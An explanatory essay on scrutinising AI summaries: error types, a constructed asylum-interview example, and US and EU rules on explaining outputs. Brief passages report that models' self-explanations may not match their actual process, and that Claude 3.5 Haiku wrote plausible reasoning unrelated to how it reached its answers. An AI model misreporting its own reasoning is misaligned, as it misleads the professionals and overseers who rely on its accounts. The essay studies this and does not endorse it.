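# What a professional needs to understand about an AI summary in order to scrutinise it

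## What an AI summary is and what scrutinising it involves

An AI summary is a new, shorter text that a language model generates from one or more source documents. Such summaries are now part of ordinary professional work. Some American hospitals offer them inside the patient record. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) names tools at Stanford and Penn Medicine, and one that the record-software company Epic builds into its product. For judges in England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, and adds that judges need to make sure the summary is accurate.

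To scrutinise an AI summary, a professional checks for themselves whether it is accurate, complete and fit for their intended use. They need to check it against its basis: the source passages, the choice of what to include, and the process that produced the wording.

### How a language model writes a summary

The software first combines the source text with a set of instructions to form the model's input. Often the product's developers write these instructions and the reader never sees them. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, published the instructions they used to turn the transcript of a medical consultation into a clinical note. One version told the model to write as the physician, to add nothing not mentioned in the transcript, to be "ultra-concise" and to preserve quantities. If the source text is very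 long, the software may search it first and pass on only the passages that look relevant, so material can be lost before the model starts writing.

The model then uses everything in the input to calculate how likely each possible next word (or part of a word) is. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text until the summary is complete. The source strongly influences these predictions, which is why most sentences in a good summary follow from it. But what the model learned in training also influences them, and no step in the basic procedure compares a finished sentence with the source. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges that a chatbot's output is the most likely combination of words and "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

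Unlike a summariser, a search tool returns existing documents for the reader to read. In technology-assisted review, which lawyers use when they disclose documents to the other side, lawyers mark some documents as relevant and the software finds similar ones in a large collection. *Advancements in Natural Language Processing for Automatic Text Summarization* (2025) distinguishes extractive summaries, which shorten a text by copying sentences or phrases from it unchanged, from abstractive summaries, which reconstruct them in new language. Language models usually write abstractive summaries. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) describes them as producing coherent, human-like summaries without special training for the task, but still having trouble with factual consistency. Some systems combine the two methods. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large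 Language Models* describes one that extracts the facts on a predefined list for heart-failure patients and then writes them up.

The sentences in an extract are copied word for word from the source, so the reader mainly has to check whether the selection was fair. A generated summary may use wording that appears nowhere in the source, so the reader must also check whether it means the same thing as the original.

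### A constructed example

The following interview and summary are invented. A caseworker is deciding an asylum claim, and the applicant's interview contains six numbered statements:

1. I ran a print shop in the capital.
2. That winter I printed leaflets for an opposition party.
3. The police arrested me at the shop on 14 March.
4. They held me for nine days.
5. I am not sure of the date of my arrest.
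6. In April my brother paid an official and I left the country.

The caseworker's software instructs a language model to summarise the interview in three sentences, to give the main events with their dates, and to cite the statements it used. The result is this:

> The applicant ran a print shop in the capital and printed leaflets for an opposition party (statements 1 and 2). Police arrested the applicant on 14 March and held them for nine days (statements 3 and 4). The applicant left the country in April after a brother paid an official (statement 6).

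Every sentence in the summary is supported and every citation is correct, but the summary leaves out the doubt in statement 5. The file also contains a court document that dates the arrest to 21 March. Someone who has read only the summary sees an applicant whose firm account conflicts with the record, whereas statement 5 would have led them to expect such a discrepancy.

A tool that only copied out statements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 would have omitted the doubt just as completely, so generation does not cause all of this.

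### Fabrication, distortion, omission and framing

A fabrication is a statement that nothing in the source supports, as it would be if the summary had included an arrest "together with two colleagues". A distortion changes the meaning of something in the source, such as turning nine days into nine weeks. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports a real case from a trial of chart summaries with ten physicians, in which the summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate".

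Researchers often call both errors "hallucination". Asgari and colleagues, for example, counted any sentence in a note without evidence in the transcript as a hallucination, then sorted these into fabrications, negations (the opposite of what someone had said), errors of context and errors of causation. The distinction is useful to a person checking a summary because a fabrication has no source to find, while a distortion has a source on the right subject and can look correct at a glance. Summaries of conversations can distort in additional ways, and *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in summaries of dialogue, has separate categories for attributing words to the wrong speaker, putting turns in the wrong order and misrepresenting a speaker's viewpoint.

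An omission is material information in the source that the summary leaves out. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what is material, since every summary leaves something out. Lin and colleagues judge whether each sentence of the source belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. A sentence that belongs but isn't covered is an omission. They also explain that omissions are harder to detect than hallucinations because a checker can find hallucinations by comparing each claim in the summary with the source, but to find omissions has to start from the whole record and decide what matters in it.

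People do not agree closely on what matters, either. For *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), experts rated how important it was for a summary to answer various questions about a document. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meeting transcripts, 0.46 for abstracts of clinical trials and only 0.16 for discussions in astrophysics papers, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Asgari and colleagues used a more practical test, counting an omission as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. This kind of test depends on the decision at hand, so the same omission can be harmless in one use and serious in another. Statement 5, for example, would hardly matter to someone compiling a list of closed print shops.

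Framing is emphasis, order or tone that sways the reader even though each statement is accurate. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives two one-sentence summaries of the same news article. The human-written one reports that a study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. The machine-written one describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both can be accurate, and the usual tests of factual accuracy do not detect the difference. A summary of the interview that opened with the payment to an official would affect how the reader interpreted everything after it. Pastorino and Moosavi count selective omission as one means of framing, so the errors of omission and framing overlap.

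The fault in the constructed summary is also hard to classify. Leaving out statement 5 is an omission, but it turns a doubtful date into a firm one, which looks like distortion. Classifications differ on such cases. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) calls dropped hedging that makes tentative claims definitive "omission of qualifiers" and files it under hallucination. It is probably most useful to describe the fault as an omission with the effect of a distortion. If the applicant had said "I think it was 14 March", comparing the summary with that one sentence would expose the loss. Here the doubt is in a separate sentence, so comparing the summary with statement 3 reveals nothing wrong.

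AI models can make claims sound more certain when they rewrite them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, then used another model, which they had validated against human judgements, to decide which version sounded more certain. In one case, a report offered chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase stated it as the explanation. When the models paraphrased single radiology sentences, the degree of certainty changed in 24 to 38 per cent of them, and four of the five models raised it more often than they lowered it. The figure was 2 to 5 per cent for whole radiology reports and 15 to 25 per cent for academic abstracts, though Belem and colleagues have not validated the whole-document method to the same standard. When they told the models to preserve meaning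 and certainty and to add nothing unsupported, the share of paraphrased scientific sentences whose certainty changed fell from about 51 to 40 per cent.

Summaries of speech may be especially likely to omit the speaker's doubts, because people in interviews express doubt with conversational phrases such as "I am not sure". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that summarising transcripts tended to remove conversational expressions of uncertainty, and that any gain in formal ones was smaller than the loss.

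### Five things a professional could know about the basis

A professional who wants to know what a summary is based on could be asking about provenance, selection, the system's error rate, its stated reasons or its internal process. People tend to conflate these under words like "transparency" and "explainability", but the caseworker would learn quite different things from each.

Provenance is a pointer from a statement in the summary to the source passage that supports it. It lets the caseworker go from "14 March" to statement 3 and confirm the date. This is a good way to catch a fabrication, and a careful reader will also catch distortions. *Where did you get that?* (2025), which concerns summaries for analysts, lists the mismatches that can appear: a wrong action, a wrong person or thing, a wrong time or place, or content that is not in the cited passage. The constructed summary has none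 of these, but none of its citations lead to statement 5. In an interview of six statements, a sharp reader might notice that statement 5 is never cited, but in a file of four hundred pages most pages go uncited, so a missing citation does not show that the summary left out something important.

Knowledge of selection covers what the summary left out and which instruction led to that, and a reader can have one without the other. The instruction in the example asks for main events with their dates. A doubt is neither, so a caseworker who saw the instruction would have reason to worry about lost qualifications in general. Only a list of the statements that the summary doesn't cover would show that a doubt had been left out, and what it was. Instructions do affect what gets omitted. When Asgari and colleagues moved to a new set that, among other things, required all important negative findings,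 major omissions over 25 consultations fell from 24 to 10. However, they changed several lines at once, so the drop can't be credited to any one of them, and ten major omissions remained under instructions that asked for "all the relevant information".

An error rate describes the system over many summaries. Asgari and colleagues, for instance, had doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes. From a rate like that, the caseworker could learn that this software loses an expression of doubt in, say, one interview out of twenty. That would be a reason to look harder, but it wouldn't show whether the software had done so in this interview. The rate also depends on what the testers counted. If they checked only whether each statement in a summary had support, they would find no errors in the constructed summary.

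The caseworker could also ask the software why it left out statement 5 and would get a fluent answer, perhaps that the summary concentrated on main events. But that answer is more generated text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, questions their faithfulness, meaning whether they match what the model did, and notes that they can vary between runs on an identical input. The study of salience tested this directly for summaries. Its experimenters requested summaries of 10 to 200 words and took the content that remained in the shorter ones to be what the model ranked highest. They also asked the models to rate the importance of the same topics. The models' behaviour was almost perfectly stable from run to run (a correlation of 0.98), but their ratings matched it only weakly, at 0.33 on average and 0.56 for the best model. Those models dated from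 2024 and earlier, and the stronger ones did better, so the gap may have narrowed since.

A much better question to ask the software is "Did the applicant express any doubt about dates?" This makes the model process the interview again, and the caseworker can check the reply against statement 5. But because it is a new query about the interview, the reply doesn't explain how the summary was produced. The caseworker also has to suspect that there was a doubt before they would think to ask.

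Finally, a professional could know something about what happened inside the model. One example is causal attribution, which estimates which parts of the input influenced the wording. It is easy to confuse with provenance, but Statement 3 supports "14 March" whether or not that passage led the model to write the date. Internal evidence can also contradict a model's stated reasons. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts how researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the computation inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where it wrote out plausible reasoning that was not the reasoning behind its answer. Translating internal states into readable text produces another account that may be inaccurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that one such technique judges a description by whether the internal state can be rebuilt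 from it, which does not require the description to be accurate.

A perfect causal attribution might show that statement 5 had almost no influence on the summary and that statement 1 had little. An engineer could use that result, but it wouldn't show which statement is important to an asylum claim. That judgement depends on the court document and on what the caseworker has to decide.

### Advisory and decision-relevant use

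How much of this a professional needs to understand depends on what the summary is for. Uses range from advisory to decision-relevant. In advisory use, the summary orients the professional, who then bases the decision on other material, including the original documents. In decision-relevant use, what the summary contains or leaves out affects the reasons for the decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary keeps judges' use of summaries near the advisory end by requiring them always to read the underlying documents. A caseworker who uses a summary to choose which pages to open, or what to ask at a second interview, is somewhere in the middle.

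*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models by what the system is allowed to do. At level 0 it explains general matters, such as what an MRI scan is. At level 1 it gathers and condenses records, for instance by pulling the list of medicines out of a discharge note. At level 2 it supports decisions by making recommendations for a particular patient, and at level 3 it drafts orders and other actions for a clinician to approve. Level 2 depends on the output of level 1, and each level inherits the unresolved problems of those below it. The paper's sample question for level 2 is "Given the summary, is MRI appropriate?", and the recommendation that answers it cannot take into account anything the summary lost.

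The levels describe systems, however, while the scale from advisory to decision-relevant describes how people use a text. A tool that only condenses records stays at level 1 even when a person acts directly on its output. The inheritance also depends on how the text is used. A caseworker who reads the constructed summary and then the interview before deciding has used the summary in an advisory way, and the missing doubt has probably done no harm. Another caseworker compares the summary with the court document and writes that the applicant's account is unreliable because the two dates of arrest differ. The refusal never mentions statement 5, and the caseworker might have decided differently after reading it.

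## What the rules require for advice and for decisions

The caseworker who refused the claim because two dates differed may owe the applicant an explanation, and the software's supplier may have owed the caseworker one. An explanation to the professional helps them judge an output before acting on it, and one to the person affected helps that person contest the result. American and European rules contain both duties, and most of these rules depend on how much an output influences a decision. Their drafters mainly had scores and recommendations in mind, so the rules are a poor fit for a summary that recommends nothing, and in several cases it is unclear whether they impose any duty.

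### The American exclusion for clinical software

In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The guidance is not binding, but the statute is, and software escapes device regulation under it only by meeting all four of these criteria:

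1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
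4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on any of them when deciding about a patient.

Each case depends on the purpose the developer intends. A tool that condenses a patient's written notes for a doctor meets criterion 1 as long as it processes only text, because FDA treats a radiologist's written report or a single blood result as medical information, and only the scan itself, or a stream of sensor readings, as an image or signal. However, one of the agency's examples of a regulated device is software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings from the patient's record to spot deterioration. A chart summary that reported falling oxygen levels overnight might come close to that example, even though it used only the record.

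Criterion 2 causes no difficulty, but Criterion 3 does because the tool recommends nothing. FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that meet Criterion 3, and gives discharge papers as an example. But the software it describes under that heading either recommends assessments before discharge, such as a pain assessment, or gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up. Both kinds of software propose things to do rather than recount the patient's history.

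Criterion 4 refers to the basis for "such recommendations". On a literal reading, a summary without recommendations would pass automatically, because it contains nothing the criterion applies to. A developer could also argue that such a summary isn't decision support at all, and that what matters is whether it has a medical purpose that would make it a device. A stricter reading would require that the doctor be able to review the summary's selection and wording. The guidance does not specify which of these interpretations is correct.

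The demanding reading seems closest to the purpose of the criterion, which is to keep the decision with the doctor. The trial summary that described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate" made no recommendation. But severity affects whether to operate, so a doctor who trusted that word would be relying on the software for a large part of the decision.

### Criterion 4 in full

To meet criterion 4, FDA recommends that developers supply four kinds of information, though they may use another approach if it also enables independent review:

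- The purpose of the product, including which professionals should use it and for which patients.
- The medical information it needs as input, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have.
- A plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. This covers the general method, the data (so that the professional can judge whether it represents their own patients) and the results of clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable.
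- Relevant information about the individual patient, along with other "knowns/unknowns" such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input data.

These recommendations apply even if the software is proprietary. The agency also warns against information overload and suggests prioritising what matters most for the decision while keeping further detail available. It adds that professionals will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to guideline criteria.

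Two of FDA's examples show how software can fail its requirements. One tool suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its labelling covers the purpose, users and outputs. But the doctor cannot tell what information it took from the record or the radiologist's report, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the suggestions. The other tool ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It discloses its inputs properly, but it neither provides the full study reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient. FDA accepts a tool for kidney failure that shows how the patient's details match the guideline and reports when expected information was missing from the record.

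A developer could adapt most of this to a summary of, say, a patient's cardiology notes. The purpose is easy to state. The inputs would be the documents the software read, the dates they cover and whether it could read scanned letters. The validation results would include an error rate. The approach falls short on information about the individual patient, because the agency's examples of unknowns are all faults in the input. In the asylum interview, the input was sound and included statement 5, but the model left it out. A medical summariser could likewise report every missing document without showing what it had omitted from the documents it read.

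The guidance says that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". Ye and colleagues warn that a recommendation based on a summary can inherit the summary's omissions, so a doctor has reason to ask whether the software worked from the record or from a summary of it.

In FDA's view, software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet criterion 4 because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. The agency also cites automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, which can lead people to follow bad advice or miss something the software did not flag. It states that this bias increases when action is urgent. FDA therefore treats software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk differently from software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. On the demanding reading, a summary for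 next week's clinic could meet the criterion, but one for a team treating an unconscious patient could not, however good its citations.

A product must meet criterion 4 to be exempt from device regulation. A product that fails it is a device, which may still be lawful to sell if it meets the rules for devices. The criterion requires information to be given to the health professional, but it doesn't give the patient a right to an explanation.

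### Summaries of a radiologist's findings

The most specific passage on summaries concerns software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings for the patient's report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A single recommendation would normally fail criterion 3, because FDA considers that a specific diagnostic output directs the professional's judgement. But FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A health professional should still review, revise and finalise the draft.

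This leniency ends if the software analyses the image itself to produce the findings or take measurements. It also ends if the recommendation draws on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources.

If the agency tolerates a draft that contains a diagnosis, it is reasonable to infer that it would also tolerate one that only condenses the findings, but that inference shouldn't be extended far. The radiologist in this example wrote the findings, or at least has them to hand, and can notice a changed word. A doctor who opens a summary of ten years of other people's notes is much less able to notice such changes, and the guidance has no equivalent example for that situation.

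### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the FDA's introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. Comments closed on 19 October.

The FDA's discussion paper assesses risk by how independently the software acts and by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists the four levels of independence: information that does not direct the user, information that does, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for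 Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency acknowledges that the first two levels may lie on a continuum. A conversation can also become more directive as it goes on. Innolitics reports that the agency would judge directiveness by substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an output count as less directive.

These scales suit a plain summary better than criterion 4 does, because an output can be incorrect without being a recommendation. A summary of a patient's heart condition would score low on how far it directs anyone, but it could score high on consequences if it misstated the severity and this led to the wrong treatment. A summary can also fall partway along the continuum. One that opens with three signs of a stroke goes some way towards recommending a scan, even if it doesn't explicitly recommend one.

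However, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices. Innolitics reads the discussion paper as suggesting that documentation tools may not be. Existing policy on decision support also remains in place. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA is considering whether a user has enough clinical knowledge to evaluate an output independently, and that it links this to criterion 4. The FDA also asks whether functions for generalists need different treatment from those for specialists. The test would then depend on what the reader already knows as well as what the developer discloses.

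### The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including helping authorities examine asylum applications and helping judges research and interpret facts. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify if it only performs a preparatory task for the assessment.

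The Act's preamble lists indexing, searching, text and speech processing and the translation of initial documents as examples of preparatory work. It does not mention summarising, though a supplier could plausibly argue that summarising is text processing. But the preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that such tasks have very low impact on the assessment that follows. A caseworker uses an index to find material in the interview, but can read a summary instead of the interview. A translation can also replace the original, and translation is on the list, so replacement alone can't rule a summary out. However, a translator is supposed to carry everything across, while a summariser has to decide what to drop, and the summary's material influence comes from that choice.

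The provider, meaning the company that develops or markets the system, assesses whether the exemption applies before selling it, based on the system's intended purpose. The two caseworkers could therefore be using the same product, classed as preparatory for both, even though it determined the outcome for only one of them. Article 25 partly addresses this by transferring the provider's duties to an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. It is doubtful whether a caseworker gradually ceasing to open the interview counts as a change of purpose.

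The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their behaviour or reliability. A summary that reports what the applicant told the interviewer is probably not profiling, but one that adds "the account appears inconsistent" may well be.

Providers who rely on the exemption must document their assessment and register the system. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the European Commission wanted to abolish this registration but the legislators refused. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, instead simplified it by removing several items, including the short summary of why the system is not high-risk. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but a caseworker or applicant can no longer expect to find the reasons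 in the register. Entries for asylum systems are in a non-public part of the register anyway.

American and European rules treat low-influence software in opposite ways. In American medicine, a supporting tool stays unregulated only if the professional can review the basis for its recommendations. Under the AI Act, a tool classed as preparatory is exempt from the duties to make its output interpretable, even though a professional may come to depend on it.

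### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

If a summariser counts as high-risk, Article 13 requires the provider to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation using it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, level of accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and disregard it when necessary. Neither article expressly requires a link from each statement to its source, but it is hard to see how someone could interpret a summary correctly without access to the documents.

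Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human was involved in the decision.

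In the example, a proper answer would tell the applicant that software had summarised the interview, that the caseworker had taken the date of arrest from the summary, and that the date conflicted with a court document. The applicant could reply that they had told the interviewer they were unsure of the date. The caseworker would not need to explain why the model dropped statement 5, but would need to know, and admit, that they relied on the summary.

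Doctors are in a different position because the exemption for preparatory tasks and the right in Article 86 both concern systems listed in Annex III, while most medical software comes under the Act, if at all, through the EU's rules on medical devices. Whether a summariser is a medical device "could be argued either way", according to Medtech Insight's *AI Clinical Summarization Tools Sit In 'Regulatory Grey Area', Experts Warn*.

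The European Union's recent amending regulation postponed the rules on classification, transparency and oversight, including Articles 6, 13 and 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

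The right in Article 86 may have little practical effect yet, because it depends on a system being high-risk, and the article that defines this for Annex III does not apply until December 2027. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today could argue that legislators chose to leave it in force, but the authority could reasonably reply that the definition it depends on does not yet apply. Under Article 111, the Act also applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new rules start only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppliers often replace the language model inside a summariser, and it is uncertain whether this would count as a significant change of design.

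Article 4 of the AI Act, which also covers exempt systems, requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff, taking account of their training and the context of use. The European Union weakened this duty in 2026, and the article now states that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy. For a caseworker who uses a preparatory summariser, this may be the only help with understanding it that the AI Act currently requires.

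### When an output is itself a decision under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When such a decision is made, Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rules seem not to apply when a caseworker reads an AI summary and then writes a refusal, because a person made the decision.

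The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and passed the figure to lenders. A woman whom a bank had refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the bank had made a decision, nobody would have had to explain the score, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

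This arguably extends to summaries, since the Court interpreted "decision" broadly and the second caseworker certainly drew strongly on the summary. But a low credit score is itself a reason to refuse, whereas "Police arrested the applicant on 14 March" supports neither outcome until someone compares it with the court document, and the caseworker made that comparison. The gap is also smaller, because an authority that holds both the interview and the summary can show the applicant how they differ. A plain summary therefore probably falls outside the ruling. One that ends with "credibility: low" would be much closer to a score, even if the supplier called it a summary.

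The Court's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains what a person must receive when Article 22 applies. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, but it could be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

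The word "actually" matters for generated text because a model's explanation of why it omitted something can misdescribe how it produced the text, and so may not meet this standard. A technical map of the model's internal activity would resemble the formula that the Court found inadequate. A useful explanation of a summary would probably identify the documents the software read, the instructions it followed and what it left out about the person. The applicant could then show why the omission mattered.

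### Two American tests of human involvement

US federal agencies apply a different threshold. Memorandum M-25-21 (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, treats AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, and train staff who use it in interpreting its output and managing its risks. People affected should have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum does not give them a general right to an explanation of the output.

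This wording suits summaries quite well because it covers any output, with or without a recommendation, and "a principal basis" allows for more than one. If a federal official refused a benefit because an AI summary conflicted with another document, the summary would be one of two principal bases for the refusal. It would not be a principal basis if the official read it and then decided from the full file. However, an agency has to classify the use in advance, when it may not know how its staff will use the summary.

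California's rules on automated decision-making, which its privacy regulator adopted in 2025 under the state's consumer privacy law, focus on the human reviewer. They cover businesses that make significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. A business that uses software for such a decision without human involvement must notify people in advance, let them opt out in many cases and, on request, explain the software's logic and how the business used its output. Companies already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

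Human involvement here means that the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reads only an AI summary of a job interview can presumably interpret it, but knowing how to use it might include knowing that summaries tend to lose doubts and qualifications. The requirement to consider other relevant information is more demanding. If the summary omits a material qualification from the interview, a recruiter who never looks at the interview itself has arguably not met this requirement. The business could then owe the candidate the explanation due for an automated decision, even though a person made the final decision.

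So the federal test depends on how much weight the output carries, while California's depends on what the reviewer knows and examines. A reviewer can pass one and fail the other. For example, a recruiter who studies the whole interview may still give the summary great weight. Courts reviewing officials' decisions have their own case law on reliance on summaries, which none of these tests replaces. The tests also don't cover a private auditor working from summaries of a company's contracts, because they concern patients, federal decisions or the rights of individuals.

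The table separates the duties by the person who benefits. Its last column describes the position of a summary with no recommendation.

| Test | Trigger | What must be explained | To whom | Plain summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA criterion 4 | Software supports a clinical decision and its developer wants it to stay outside device regulation | Purpose, inputs, method, data, validation, and knowns and unknowns about the patient | Health professional | Unclear, since there is no recommendation to review |
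| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk system (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Purpose, accuracy, limits and how to interpret the output | Deployer and the staff who oversee the system | Exempt if listed in Annex III and genuinely preparatory |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Output is a principal basis for a significant federal decision | How to interpret the output and manage its risks, through training | Agency staff | Covered if the official relies on it enough |
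| California, human involvement | Business uses software output in a significant decision | No set explanation, but the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output | Human reviewer | Reading the summary alone may not be enough |
| California, access right | Significant decision without human involvement | Logic, and how the business used the output | Person affected, on request | Covered if the reviewer's involvement falls short |
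| AI Act, Article 86 | Adverse decision based on an Annex III high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Person affected, on request | Not covered if the system is exempt |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision, including a score on which others draw strongly | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Person affected, on request | Probably not covered unless it contains a verdict |

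## The view that being able to check the sources is enough

Several of the rules above call for a professional to review or interpret an output, but they do not specify how much of the software that person must understand. One view is that they need not understand any of it, provided they can easily check each statement in the summary against its source. On this view, the caseworker needs the citation that leads from "14 March" to statement 3, but not an explanation of how the model produced the date.

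### Why checking might be enough

The argument comes from research on AI systems that recommend decisions. Many experiments added explanations to the recommendations, usually by showing which facts had influenced the model most, but most of these experiments found little benefit. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a reason: an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the recommendation.

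The main example is a maze. The software reports that a route exists from the entrance to the exit, and a person has to decide whether that is right. Without an explanation, they must either trust the software or solve the maze themselves. If the software draws the route, they can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much easier than finding one. They don't need to know how the software searched.

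Highlighted text can also let the reader check an answer, depending on the question. If the software answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives this birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader learns what influenced the model but not whether the classification is right, because the review may go on to call the film terrible.

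Fok and Weld listed 29 experiments and looked for cases where a person and the software together did better than either alone. This happened in all five experiments where the explanation let people verify the software's recommendation, but in only three of the other 24. In those three experiments, people did as well with just the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but five experiments is a small number, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

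They also thought that most decisions do not allow easy verification. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. A summary should be easier to verify. The interview shows whether the applicant reported being arrested by the police on 14 March, though not whether the arrest happened. Checking this takes skill in reading asylum interviews, which a caseworker has, rather than knowledge of language models, which they probably lack. The check stays the same when the supplier replaces the model, and the applicant's lawyer can repeat it.

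In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) use a convenient test of whether a source supports a statement. They put "according to" and the cited passage in front of the statement. "According to statement 3, the police arrested the applicant on 14 March" passes, but it would fail if the summary had added "together with two colleagues". Like any check that starts from the summary, this test can't reveal an omission.

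### How software attaches sources to statements

The simplest method is for the model to cite as it writes. The software splits the source into numbered passages and instructs the model to mark each sentence with the number of a passage that supports it. For example, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, told models to use only the numbered passages, to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. The model predicts the number the same way it predicts words, so it can write a wrong number as fluently as a wrong date. *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) describes this method as efficient, because it takes a single pass, but dependent on how well the model follows the requested format.

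Alternatively, the software can write the summary first, then look for sources by comparing each claim in the summary with every sentence in the source. It can score each pair by the share of the claim's words that also occur in the source sentence. "Police arrested the applicant on 14 March" has seven words. Six of them occur in statement 3, for a score of 0.86. Only "the" occurs in statement 5 ("I am not sure of the date of my arrest"), for a score of 0.14.

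Another way is to compare meanings. A model converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. Comparing these lists might rank statement 5 much higher, because it is also about the date of an arrest. The caseworker could then find the doubt, even though none of the summary's citations led to it.

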